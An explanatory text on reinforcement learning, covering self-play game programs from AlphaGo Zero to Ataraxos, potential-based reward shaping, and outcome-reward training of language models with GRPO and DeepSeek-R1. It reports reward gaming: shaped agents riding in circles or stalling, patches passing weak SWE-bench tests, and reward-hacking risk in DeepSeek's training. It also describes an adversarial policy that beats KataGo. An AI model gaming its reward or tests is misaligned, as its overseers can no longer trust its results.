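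Tesauro suspected that the dice had also helped. They force the learner into varied positions and ensure that even random games end. Without dice, a program playing itself might settle into a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go. Tesauro expected games without dice to need some artificial source of randomness.

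### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

The next major test was Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and random play.

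The program has one neural network, which takes a position and produces a probability P for each possible move and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. With these outputs alone, the program is a strong player but not a champion. It improves on them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that samples promising lines of play instead of trying every move.

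The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For each move in the tree, it stores the number of visits so far, n, and the average value found beyond that move, Q. Each pass starts at the top and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

```
score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)
```

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as visits accumulate, and Q takes over. Suppose a position has three legal moves, N is 100 and c is 1:

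| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.28 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.10 + 0.3 × 10/11 = 0.37 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.15 + 0.2 × 10/31 = 0.21 |

The search explores B, although A has the better average so far, because ten visits are not much evidence. If B's average stays at 0.10, the search goes back to A after six more visits.

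When a pass reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update the average of every move along the path, increasing each move's visit count by one. The value's sign flips at each level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the new position below B is worth 0.7 to the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average rises from 0.10 to (10 × 0.10 + 0.7)/11, or 0.15. Earlier Go programs judged new positions by playing quick games from there to the end, but AlphaGo Zero uses only v.

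After 1,600 passes, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program picks a move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visits, so that games differ. After that, it takes the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree so that any move might be tried. These measures supply the randomness that Tesauro thought a game without dice would need.

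At the end of the game, the winner's positions get the label z = 1 and the loser's get z = −1. Every position also has a second label, the share of visits that each move received, written π. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × ln P + k × (sum of the squared weights)
```

in which the middle sum covers all the moves and k is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the search stopped at the 100 visits in the table, and the player to move went on to win after the network had predicted v = 0.2. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it pushes v up. The visit shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, against network probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the second term 1.02. Its lowest possible value, 0.90, comes when the probabilities equal the visit shares. So training raises the probabilities of A and C and lowers that of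 B.

AlphaGo Zero learns its value estimates by plain Monte Carlo learning, but handles credit assignment for moves differently. It trains towards the moves that its search favoured, whoever won, whereas a simple policy gradient would reinforce the blunders in a won game along with the good moves. A sound opening move in a lost game still gets a high target if the value estimates guiding the search are good.

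The improved network makes the next searches better, which in turn give it better targets to learn from, and the cycle repeats. To keep the network from getting worse, each new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could generate training games.

In the first run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had used human games in training and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Search accounts for much of this strength. The large network had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

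Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It mastered the "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners soon encounter it.

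The program did need some human knowledge, despite the phrase "without human knowledge" in the paper's title. It had the exact rules for its search, a network shaped to fit the grid, and the information that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The researchers also had to decide how to determine the result, because human scoring rules are ambiguous if play stops before the borders of territories are settled. They trained the program with stricter rules that can score any final board.

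### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training separately for each game. It dropped the rotations and reflections of the board, which don't work in chess, and predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, since chess games are often drawn. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero still won their match, because its training let it focus its much smaller search on better moves.

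MuZero could search ahead without being given a game's rules, though it still needed a working copy of each game to practise on. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that turns the agent's observations into an internal state, then predicts how that state will change after each action, along with the reward, the value and the best next moves. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as those predictions are accurate. MuZero matched the earlier programs' superhuman play at board games and set records on Atari video games.

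### Hidden information

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns the rank of an opposing piece only when it attacks or is attacked. Because these ranks are hidden, the kind of search that works in Go does not work in Stratego.

In Stratego, unlike in chess, the value of a position depends on how the players got there. Suppose a player chases an enemy piece of rank 8 with a piece the opponent hasn't identified. If the player does this only with a 9 or a 10, the opponent should run. But if the opponent always runs, the player can chase with a Scout, which is only a 2. If the player does that too often, the opponent should stand and fight. The value of chasing with the Scout therefore depends on how often the player would have chased with a 10.

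Successful poker programs handle this by tracking every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements for each player.

Self-play also becomes unstable, as in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. If the first favours heads, the second learns to favour tails, so the first switches to tails, and they can cycle like this forever. The stable solution is for both to choose at random with equal chances. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't be exploited, even by an opponent who knows the strategy.

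DeepMind built DeepNash to learn such a strategy for Stratego. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, stop the cycling with a temporary change to the rewards. They pick a reference policy and charge each player for departing from it:

```
adjusted reward = reward − η × ln(own probability / reference probability)
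                         + η × ln(opponent's probability / opponent's reference)
```

The probabilities are those of the actions taken, and η sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, learning settles at a fixed point, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In their example of matching pennies, the reference starts at 99.9% heads and η is 0.2. The first round settles with one player showing heads 90% of the time and the other 26%. Later rounds approach 50% for both.

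DeepNash used this method with a large neural network and no search. It learned to bluff. In one game it chased an 8 with a Scout. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the 10, attacked it with the Spy, the only piece that can beat a 10 by attacking, and lost the Spy. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in the site's rankings.

That was expert play, but not the best in the world. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the strongest players had mostly left Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history.

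Their own program, Ataraxos, is far stronger. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both from the results of self-play. As in DeepNash, a penalty discourages policies from straying too far from a reference, but here the reference is a simple random policy. Training starts with a strong penalty and large updates to the move network for fast progress, then gradually reduces both to allow finer improvement. The program also trains only on moves whose estimated advantage is strongly positive or strongly negative. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to the researchers' surprise, improved the final result.

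Ataraxos can search because a third network predicts the opponent's arrangement from what a player can see. This network is trained on self-play games, where the hidden pieces are on record. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements, plays each candidate move out for up to 40 turns under them, and averages the predicted results. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the better candidates, but only part of the way, because there is a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. Search with this penalty raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, while search without it lowered the rating to 1,733. The simulated games assume an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, so without the penalty, search finds moves that work only against such an opponent.

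In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Niemeijer and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games were spread over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
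| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| World championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

The cost estimate for DeepNash is rough because it relies on one researcher's memory of how long training took. The two programs never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

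Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. The equilibrium guarantee for two opposed players doesn't cover these games, so the method seems useful even where that guarantee doesn't apply. Like Ataraxos, the program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) needed little computing power. It reached superhuman play in a real-time strategy game from wins and losses alone, after seven days of training on four graphics processors.

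### What is missing outside games

Outside board games, fast simulation is usually the first condition to be missing. If a delivery takes ten minutes, one robot would need 93 years to make as many deliveries as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. Tesauro gave financial trading as another example, since a program can't replay a market the way it can replay a board game and has only a fixed amount of history to learn from. Sokota and colleagues likewise limit their hopes to problems with fast and accurate simulators. MuZero can learn the rules, but this doesn't remove the limit, because it needed a great deal of play to learn them.

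Most tasks also lack an opponent. A road doesn't become harder as a robot improves, so a beginner may fail almost every time and an expert may succeed almost every time. Either way, the results carry little information, so someone has to supply tasks of suitable difficulty.

Few tasks end in a plain win or loss. AlphaGo Zero gets the same reward for winning by half a point as by fifty, which is what the rules of Go intend. But a parcel can arrive late, wet or at the neighbour's house, and a designer who gives every delivery a reward of 1 ignores those differences.

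### Beating superhuman programs at Go

Even when every condition holds, a program that learns to play well against copies of itself may still play badly against other opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed this with KataGo, a freely available program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The researchers trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

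The attack still worked when KataGo searched more, using up to 10 million visits per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. It fits Tesauro's old worry about self-play, because two copies of a program that share a blind spot seldom exploit it.

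KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense. The researchers trained their earlier attacker a little further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks. Another round of training produced an attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. This attacker's rings are larger and longer than the original ones, but a human player can still deal with them easily.

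The defence helped, since the newer attackers win less often than the first one did against the undefended program. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network with a different architecture, but newly trained attackers beat those defences too. Niemeijer's 20 games were a light test of Ataraxos by comparison, because a trained attacker can search for a weakness over millions of games.

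## Adding rewards along the way without changing the goal

A robot learning alone doesn't get the early wins that self-play usually provides. In the task with 20 two-way choices, it would need about a million random attempts to succeed once. Researchers call such rare rewards sparse. The obvious remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the agent for progress as well as success, but careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do.

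### Paid to go in circles

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. A cyclist rides along a row of four squares and then into the goal. Each step has a reward of −1, except that entering the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right along the row. Each of those steps then has a reward of 2, while a step to the left still has −1, so going right and back again adds 1 to the return. Riding straight to the goal has a return of 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. One detour raises it to 107, and two raise it to 108. Without discounting, the agent always does better by putting off the goal.

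Discounting can hide the fault in the bonus. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth 103 and going back and forth forever is worth 51, so the bonus does no harm. At γ = 0.999, riding straight to the goal is worth 106 and going back and forth is worth 501, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports the same problem on a harder task. An agent used a version of Sarsa to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

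### Charging for steps back

The cyclist's designer can fix the bonus by also subtracting 3 for each step to the left. A step right and a step back then give a total reward of 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a step from s to s′, the added reward is

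```
γφ(s′) − φ(s)
```

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting them as usual:

```
  [γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …
= −φ(s₀) + γᵀφ(last state)
```

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the two end terms remain. If the last state has a potential of 0, the total is −φ(s₀). This depends only on where the episode began, so the agent can't change it. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged, including which one is best. If the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

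The robot can leave a parcel in a locker for a reward of 0.5 or drive to the customer's door for a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. Its designer might set the potentials to 0 for the depot, 0.5 for the road, 0.8 for the door and 0 for a finished job.

| Step | Original reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to locker, job ends | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Depot to road | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
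| Stuck in traffic | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Road to door | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Handing over, job ends | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.2 |

On a clear road, driving has a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.81 with shaping, the same as the 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 without it. Shaping gives the robot most of its reward on the first step and lowers the handover reward from 1 to 0.2, which offsets the rewards added earlier.

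An added reward can be positive even when the robot makes no progress, which can look like a mistake. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, again with γ = 0.9. A robot that stands still 10 metres away earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. With discounting, these rewards add up to 10 over an endless wait, but every route to the goal also collects 10 in added rewards, so waiting has no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards even though looping can't raise the total.

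Ng and his colleagues also proved that any other way of adding rewards to steps, apart from rescaling all the rewards, can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may find a different bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, but no general theorem guarantees this.

### The last step of an episode

The proof requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the episode, which is easy to get wrong when a time limit ends it. Suppose the robot's shift lasts two steps. It can drive to the door but has no time to hand over the parcel, so it should use the locker and earn 0.5. If the door keeps its potential of 0.8 when the shift ends, driving earns 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.65 on a clear road and 0.60 on average. This is more than the locker earns, so the robot will drive and deliver nothing. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward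 Shaping* (2024) identifies this leftover term as a bias that appears whenever training cuts episodes short. Counting the final potential as 0 in whatever state the episode ends removes the bias.

The drawback is that if only the goal earns a reward, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal now have the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. An agent that learns only from whole returns therefore gets no help from shaping before its first success. Shaping does help agents that update on single steps, as in temporal-difference learning, because they can use the 0.45 for reaching the road before the episode ends.

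### Finding a good potential

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With it, the best action in every state has an expected shaped return of 0 and every worse action has less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew that function wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes how Ng and his colleagues made two such estimates. On a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and about 80% of moves succeed, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative. In a second task, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, which makes five stages. When the agent has finished two stages, they assume it is halfway through the third, and so halfway through the trip. If the whole trip takes about 50 steps, about 25 remain, so the potential is −25.

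A bad estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q-values start out higher by the potential. With nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. In a small problem, the designer can therefore set the starting values instead of adding shaping rewards. The equivalence also means that shaping carries the same known risk as setting starting values. If the values start too low, the number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In tasks without randomness, the growth is only polynomial when the values start too high, because an action's estimated value falls after the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to the others.

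The potential can change during training, and an earlier proof shows that the guarantee still holds when it does. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this proof and gets its potential from a model that interprets images. For a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary bonuses, but were much less sensitive to their scale, which reduces the tuning needed.

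The theorem describes which policies are best, but not which policy an agent will have reached by the end of a limited training run. The clearest evidence on that comes from two programs for the same game, one trained with shaping and one without.

### Generals.io, with shaping and without

In the online strategy game Generals.io, each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. A player wins by capturing the enemy's general. Armies grow faster for a player who holds more land and castles. Players see only their own squares and the squares next to them. A beginner moving at random almost never finds the enemy general, so self-play alone doesn't produce wins.

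Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, got around this with imitation. They took 347,000 recorded games, kept 16,320 with strong players, and trained a network to predict the players' moves. They then improved it by self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent soon settled into one style, gathering an army and attacking, which good defenders could beat. To get it out of that habit, they added shaping with the potential

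```
φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles
```

where each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's total and the enemy's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Finally, they had the agent play against a pool of three earlier versions instead of only the latest. They played 2,000 games between each pair of versions.

| Version | Win rate against the version above |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | |
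| With self-play | 68.8% |
| With shaping | 71.9% |
| With a pool of opponents | 70.2% |

The final agent reached the top 25 on the public ladder for one-on-one games. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program, but about 10% of its games against the top five humans.

The project's write-up, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, describes several agents trained with different weights on land, army and castles. By the theorem, they all had the same best policies, but the choice of weights still affected how they played in practice. One expanded harder, another hoarded its army and another went for castles. All of them comfortably beat the unshaped agent, so the shaping worked.

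Straka and colleagues' 2026 agent dropped imitation, shaping and the pool. Its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or 0 if a game reached 2,048 turns. The discount factor was 1, although games in training lasted about 730 turns. A lower discount factor would encourage a losing agent to stall, because a later loss would count for less. According to the write-up, it would also lead a winning agent to take risks to finish sooner.

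This agent took first place in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the ladder. Its record against the two top humans was 199 wins and 70 losses according to the write-up, and 221 wins and 85 losses according to the paper, whose count runs to September 2026. By the time of the write-up, the agent had dropped to second as other people built on its published code.

Much more experience made this possible. The new simulator runs on a graphics processor at up to 42.8 million turns per second, about 4,900 times the old one's peak. The first agent learned from 143 million samples. According to the write-up, the second trained for 260 billion steps, but the settings in the paper imply about 80 billion, counting both players. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the first agent's total. Filtering moves by their estimated advantage, as Ataraxos did, also roughly halved the computation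 needed for each round of training.

Speed alone didn't get the agent its first win, so the researchers started training games with the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart, where even a clumsy player sometimes captures one. Once the agent beat a random player in 60% of test games, they moved the generals further apart, reaching the full distance of 17 squares or more in the fifth stage. The agent's input also included a hand-made memory of where it had seen enemy armies, castles and generals.

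Shaping seems to save training time, but the saving shrinks with more training. Straka and his colleagues trained four pairs of agents that differed only in whether they received shaping rewards. The shaped agents started slightly behind, but after 24 hours on one processor they won 75% of games against their partners. After 48 hours they won 65%, with two pairs level and the shaped agents in the other two still far ahead. The write-up also reports an earlier test in which shaped agents learned more slowly and later got worse, and argues that shaping biases an agent that has plenty of data. The later experiment is better evidence because it isolates the effect of shaping and repeats the comparison four times. Nobody has run the shaped version at full scale, so whether the gap closes completely is unknown.

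In that experiment, an agent with 20% more army and 10% more land than its opponent has a potential of about 0.22. From there, a win has a shaped return of 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 and a loss has −1 − 0.22 = −1.22. Shaping therefore gives less credit for winning from ahead than for winning from behind, much as subtracting a baseline would.

### Other routes to a distant reward

Starting near the goal, as the second agent did, is a simple kind of curriculum. In the task with 20 two-way choices, an agent that starts one choice from the end succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that choice, it starts two from the end, where only one choice is new. It should find the whole path in about 40 attempts instead of a million, plus whatever practice it needs to remember each step. The method requires a simulator that can start anywhere, or somebody to carry the robot to the customer's door. Learning can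 also stall despite the curriculum. When Straka and his colleagues tested their filter for informative moves, two of the five agents that kept only a quarter of the moves stayed at a beginner's level for about 16 and 20 hours of a 24-hour run. The agent may also learn the wrong lesson in the early stages, since castles hardly matter when the generals are a few squares apart.

Training on demonstrations avoids random play. Imitation alone put the first Generals.io agent at about 150th place on the ladder. But imitation copies whatever is in the records. Both players were idle in many of the raw games, and a network trained on the raw data learned to do nothing, because that was the most common move. Even after the researchers removed those games, the imitator was easy to exploit, and self-play from that starting point led straight to the all-out attacking style.

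A third approach moves the final reward back to the steps that earned it. The best-known method is RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019. A network with a memory forecasts the final reward after every step, and each step's reward is the change in the forecast. If the forecast rises from 0 to 0.1 when the robot loads the parcel, to 0.7 when it finds the right building and to 1 at the handover, the rewards for the three steps are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. They still add up to 1, so the return is the same unless there is discounting, which makes earlier rewards count for more.

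In *SpikeCredit*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a related method in which a network learns how much of the final score to assign to each step. They tested it on four simulated bodies that had to learn to move, with one score at the end of each episode. Late in training, returns were 723% to 1,781% higher than those of the same kind of network trained on the final score alone. Increases that large mean the baseline had learned very little. On one task, the method beat an agent that received ordinary rewards at every step.

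Yu and her colleagues acknowledge that many ways of dividing credit fit the same final score. If the robot happens to ring a bell on every successful delivery, a network may assign the credit to ringing the bell. Moving rewards to earlier steps also doesn't help before the first success, because there is no reward to move.

Exploration bonuses reward the agent for seeing something new, which requires no measure of progress. One common bonus is 1/√n for the nth sighting of the same thing, so the first sighting adds 1 to the reward and the hundredth adds 0.1. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues used this type of bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb, jump and collect keys for a long time before scoring. After 50 million frames of play, their agent had seen 15 rooms, while an agent without the bonus had seen two.

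A bonus for novelty can, however, lead an agent away from useful information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ring but turns off the display. Or it can leave the display on and see random digits and colours, generated by a rule it already knows. They prove that every policy that maximises a certain count-based bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximises a bonus for surprising observations, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The random display stays surprising forever, but the agent learns nothing from it. Rewarding the total information gained about how the world works avoids this problem when there are finitely many possibilities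 and no discounting, but an agent in a complicated world can seldom calculate that reward.

An exploration bonus also changes the goal while it lasts, since an agent may prefer finding new rooms to finishing the game. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts such bonuses into potential-based form, using a potential that can depend on the whole history and is 0 at the end of the episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to shrink the added rewards to zero during training.

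### Rules for choosing

Before adding anything, it is worth running an untrained agent for a few thousand episodes and counting its successes. If the full training run would contain thousands of them, the plain reward may be enough, and it leaves the designer nothing to get wrong. Otherwise, the choice depends on what is available:

| What the designer has | What to try | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
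| A simulator that can start anywhere | Starts near the goal, moving back as the agent improves | Success from the real starting point |
| Records of competent behaviour | Imitation first, then rewards | Whether the records contain idle or careless runs |
| A fair idea of which states are promising | Potential-based shaping | A potential of 0 at every kind of ending |
| Some successes in long episodes | Moving the final reward back | Whether the credited steps really cause success |
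| None of these | An exploration bonus that fades out | Whether anything random can hold the agent's attention |

These methods can also be used together. The first Generals.io agent used both imitation and shaping, and the shaped agents in the later experiment also started near the goal.

Before training with any added reward, the designer should work out by hand the returns for going in a circle, standing still and running out of time just short of the goal. If any of these is higher than the return for success, an agent may well learn that behavior. During training, the designer should track the original reward, because the shaped one can rise while the agent gets no better at the task. If the budget is short, it also helps to train two or three agents with different potentials and compare how they behave. Some differences may come from chance, so each potential needs several random seeds.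 When there is time, the last part of training should use the original reward alone.

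## Training language models on final results

Language models often train on the final reward alone, without shaping. They can do this because they start out better than random. A model that has learned to predict a large part of the internet's text already solves some mathematics problems, so a few of its attempts usually succeed and training can reinforce them.

### How an answer becomes an episode

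A language model writes one token at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit, and a checker then scores the result. An answer of 2,000 tokens is therefore an episode with 2,000 actions and one reward. Language model researchers call this terminal reward an outcome reward.

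On a computer task, the model repeatedly writes tool calls, such as web searches or commands, and other software runs each one and adds the result to the text. Researchers often count each tool call, together with the reasoning before it, as one action. Training adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, since the model didn't choose the text of the results.

### What can check a result

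| Task | Usual checker | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | A program compares the final answer with the known one | Wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Programming exercises | A program runs the code on test cases | Bugs that the tests don't cover |
| Repairing software | The project's tests, or a comparison with the real fix | Weak tests, or good fixes that look different from the real one |
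| Search questions | A comparison with a short known answer | Lucky guesses |
| Simulated shops and households | A program inspects what the agent bought or moved | Anything the simulator doesn't record |
| Open-ended writing | A reward model, or a language model with a list of criteria | Answers that only look good |

The reward can be a very simple comparison between the model's output and the real fix. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes a system called SWE-RL that trained on this kind of reward and then solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a system worked out a correct fix, however. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite an audit of patches that had passed the original SWE-bench tests. About 31% passed only because the tests were too weak, and in another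 33% the issue report or its comments gave away the solution.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so developers mostly train a reward model on comparisons between responses. A language model can make these comparisons instead of people. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each pair of responses four times, in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs that had a clear winner and responses of similar length, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long answers.

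### Group-relative policy optimisation, step by step

The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value function alongside the language model to supply a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out two drawbacks. The value function is usually another network of about the same size, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last one gets a score. The paper introduced group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which replaces the value function with the average score of several attempts at the same question:

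1. The current model makes a group of attempts at one question.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Every token in the attempt gets that advantage.
5. Training raises the probabilities of tokens with positive advantages and lowers those of tokens with negative ones.

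Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If a failed attempt contains nineteen correct lines and one arithmetic slip, the tokens in all twenty lines get −0.58. Likewise, a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets +1.73. As with Monte Carlo learning, these errors average out only over many attempts.

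When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no information about which attempts were better. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64 contain no successes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per question than PPO, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

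Two limits keep the fifth step from changing the model too much. The first restricts how far training pushes each token's probability from its value when the model wrote the attempt. For example, a token with a positive advantage commonly gets no further push in that batch once its probability has risen by a fifth. The second, called the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself.

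### DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became the usual method after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reported that a large language model could learn to reason without studying worked solutions. The researchers trained this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the DeepSeek-V3 base model. Programs scored whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places, and the reward was the sum of the two scores.

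Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer during training, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Training did not reward these behaviors directly, but attempts that included them presumably succeeded more often.

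The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the next stages. The company trained the model to imitate about 800,000 selected samples, including its own best answers, and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. That round used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

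### What has changed since

The basic method is still in use. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, uses GRPO's advantage formula and a rule-based checker. Most of the changes are to details, and many come from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO.

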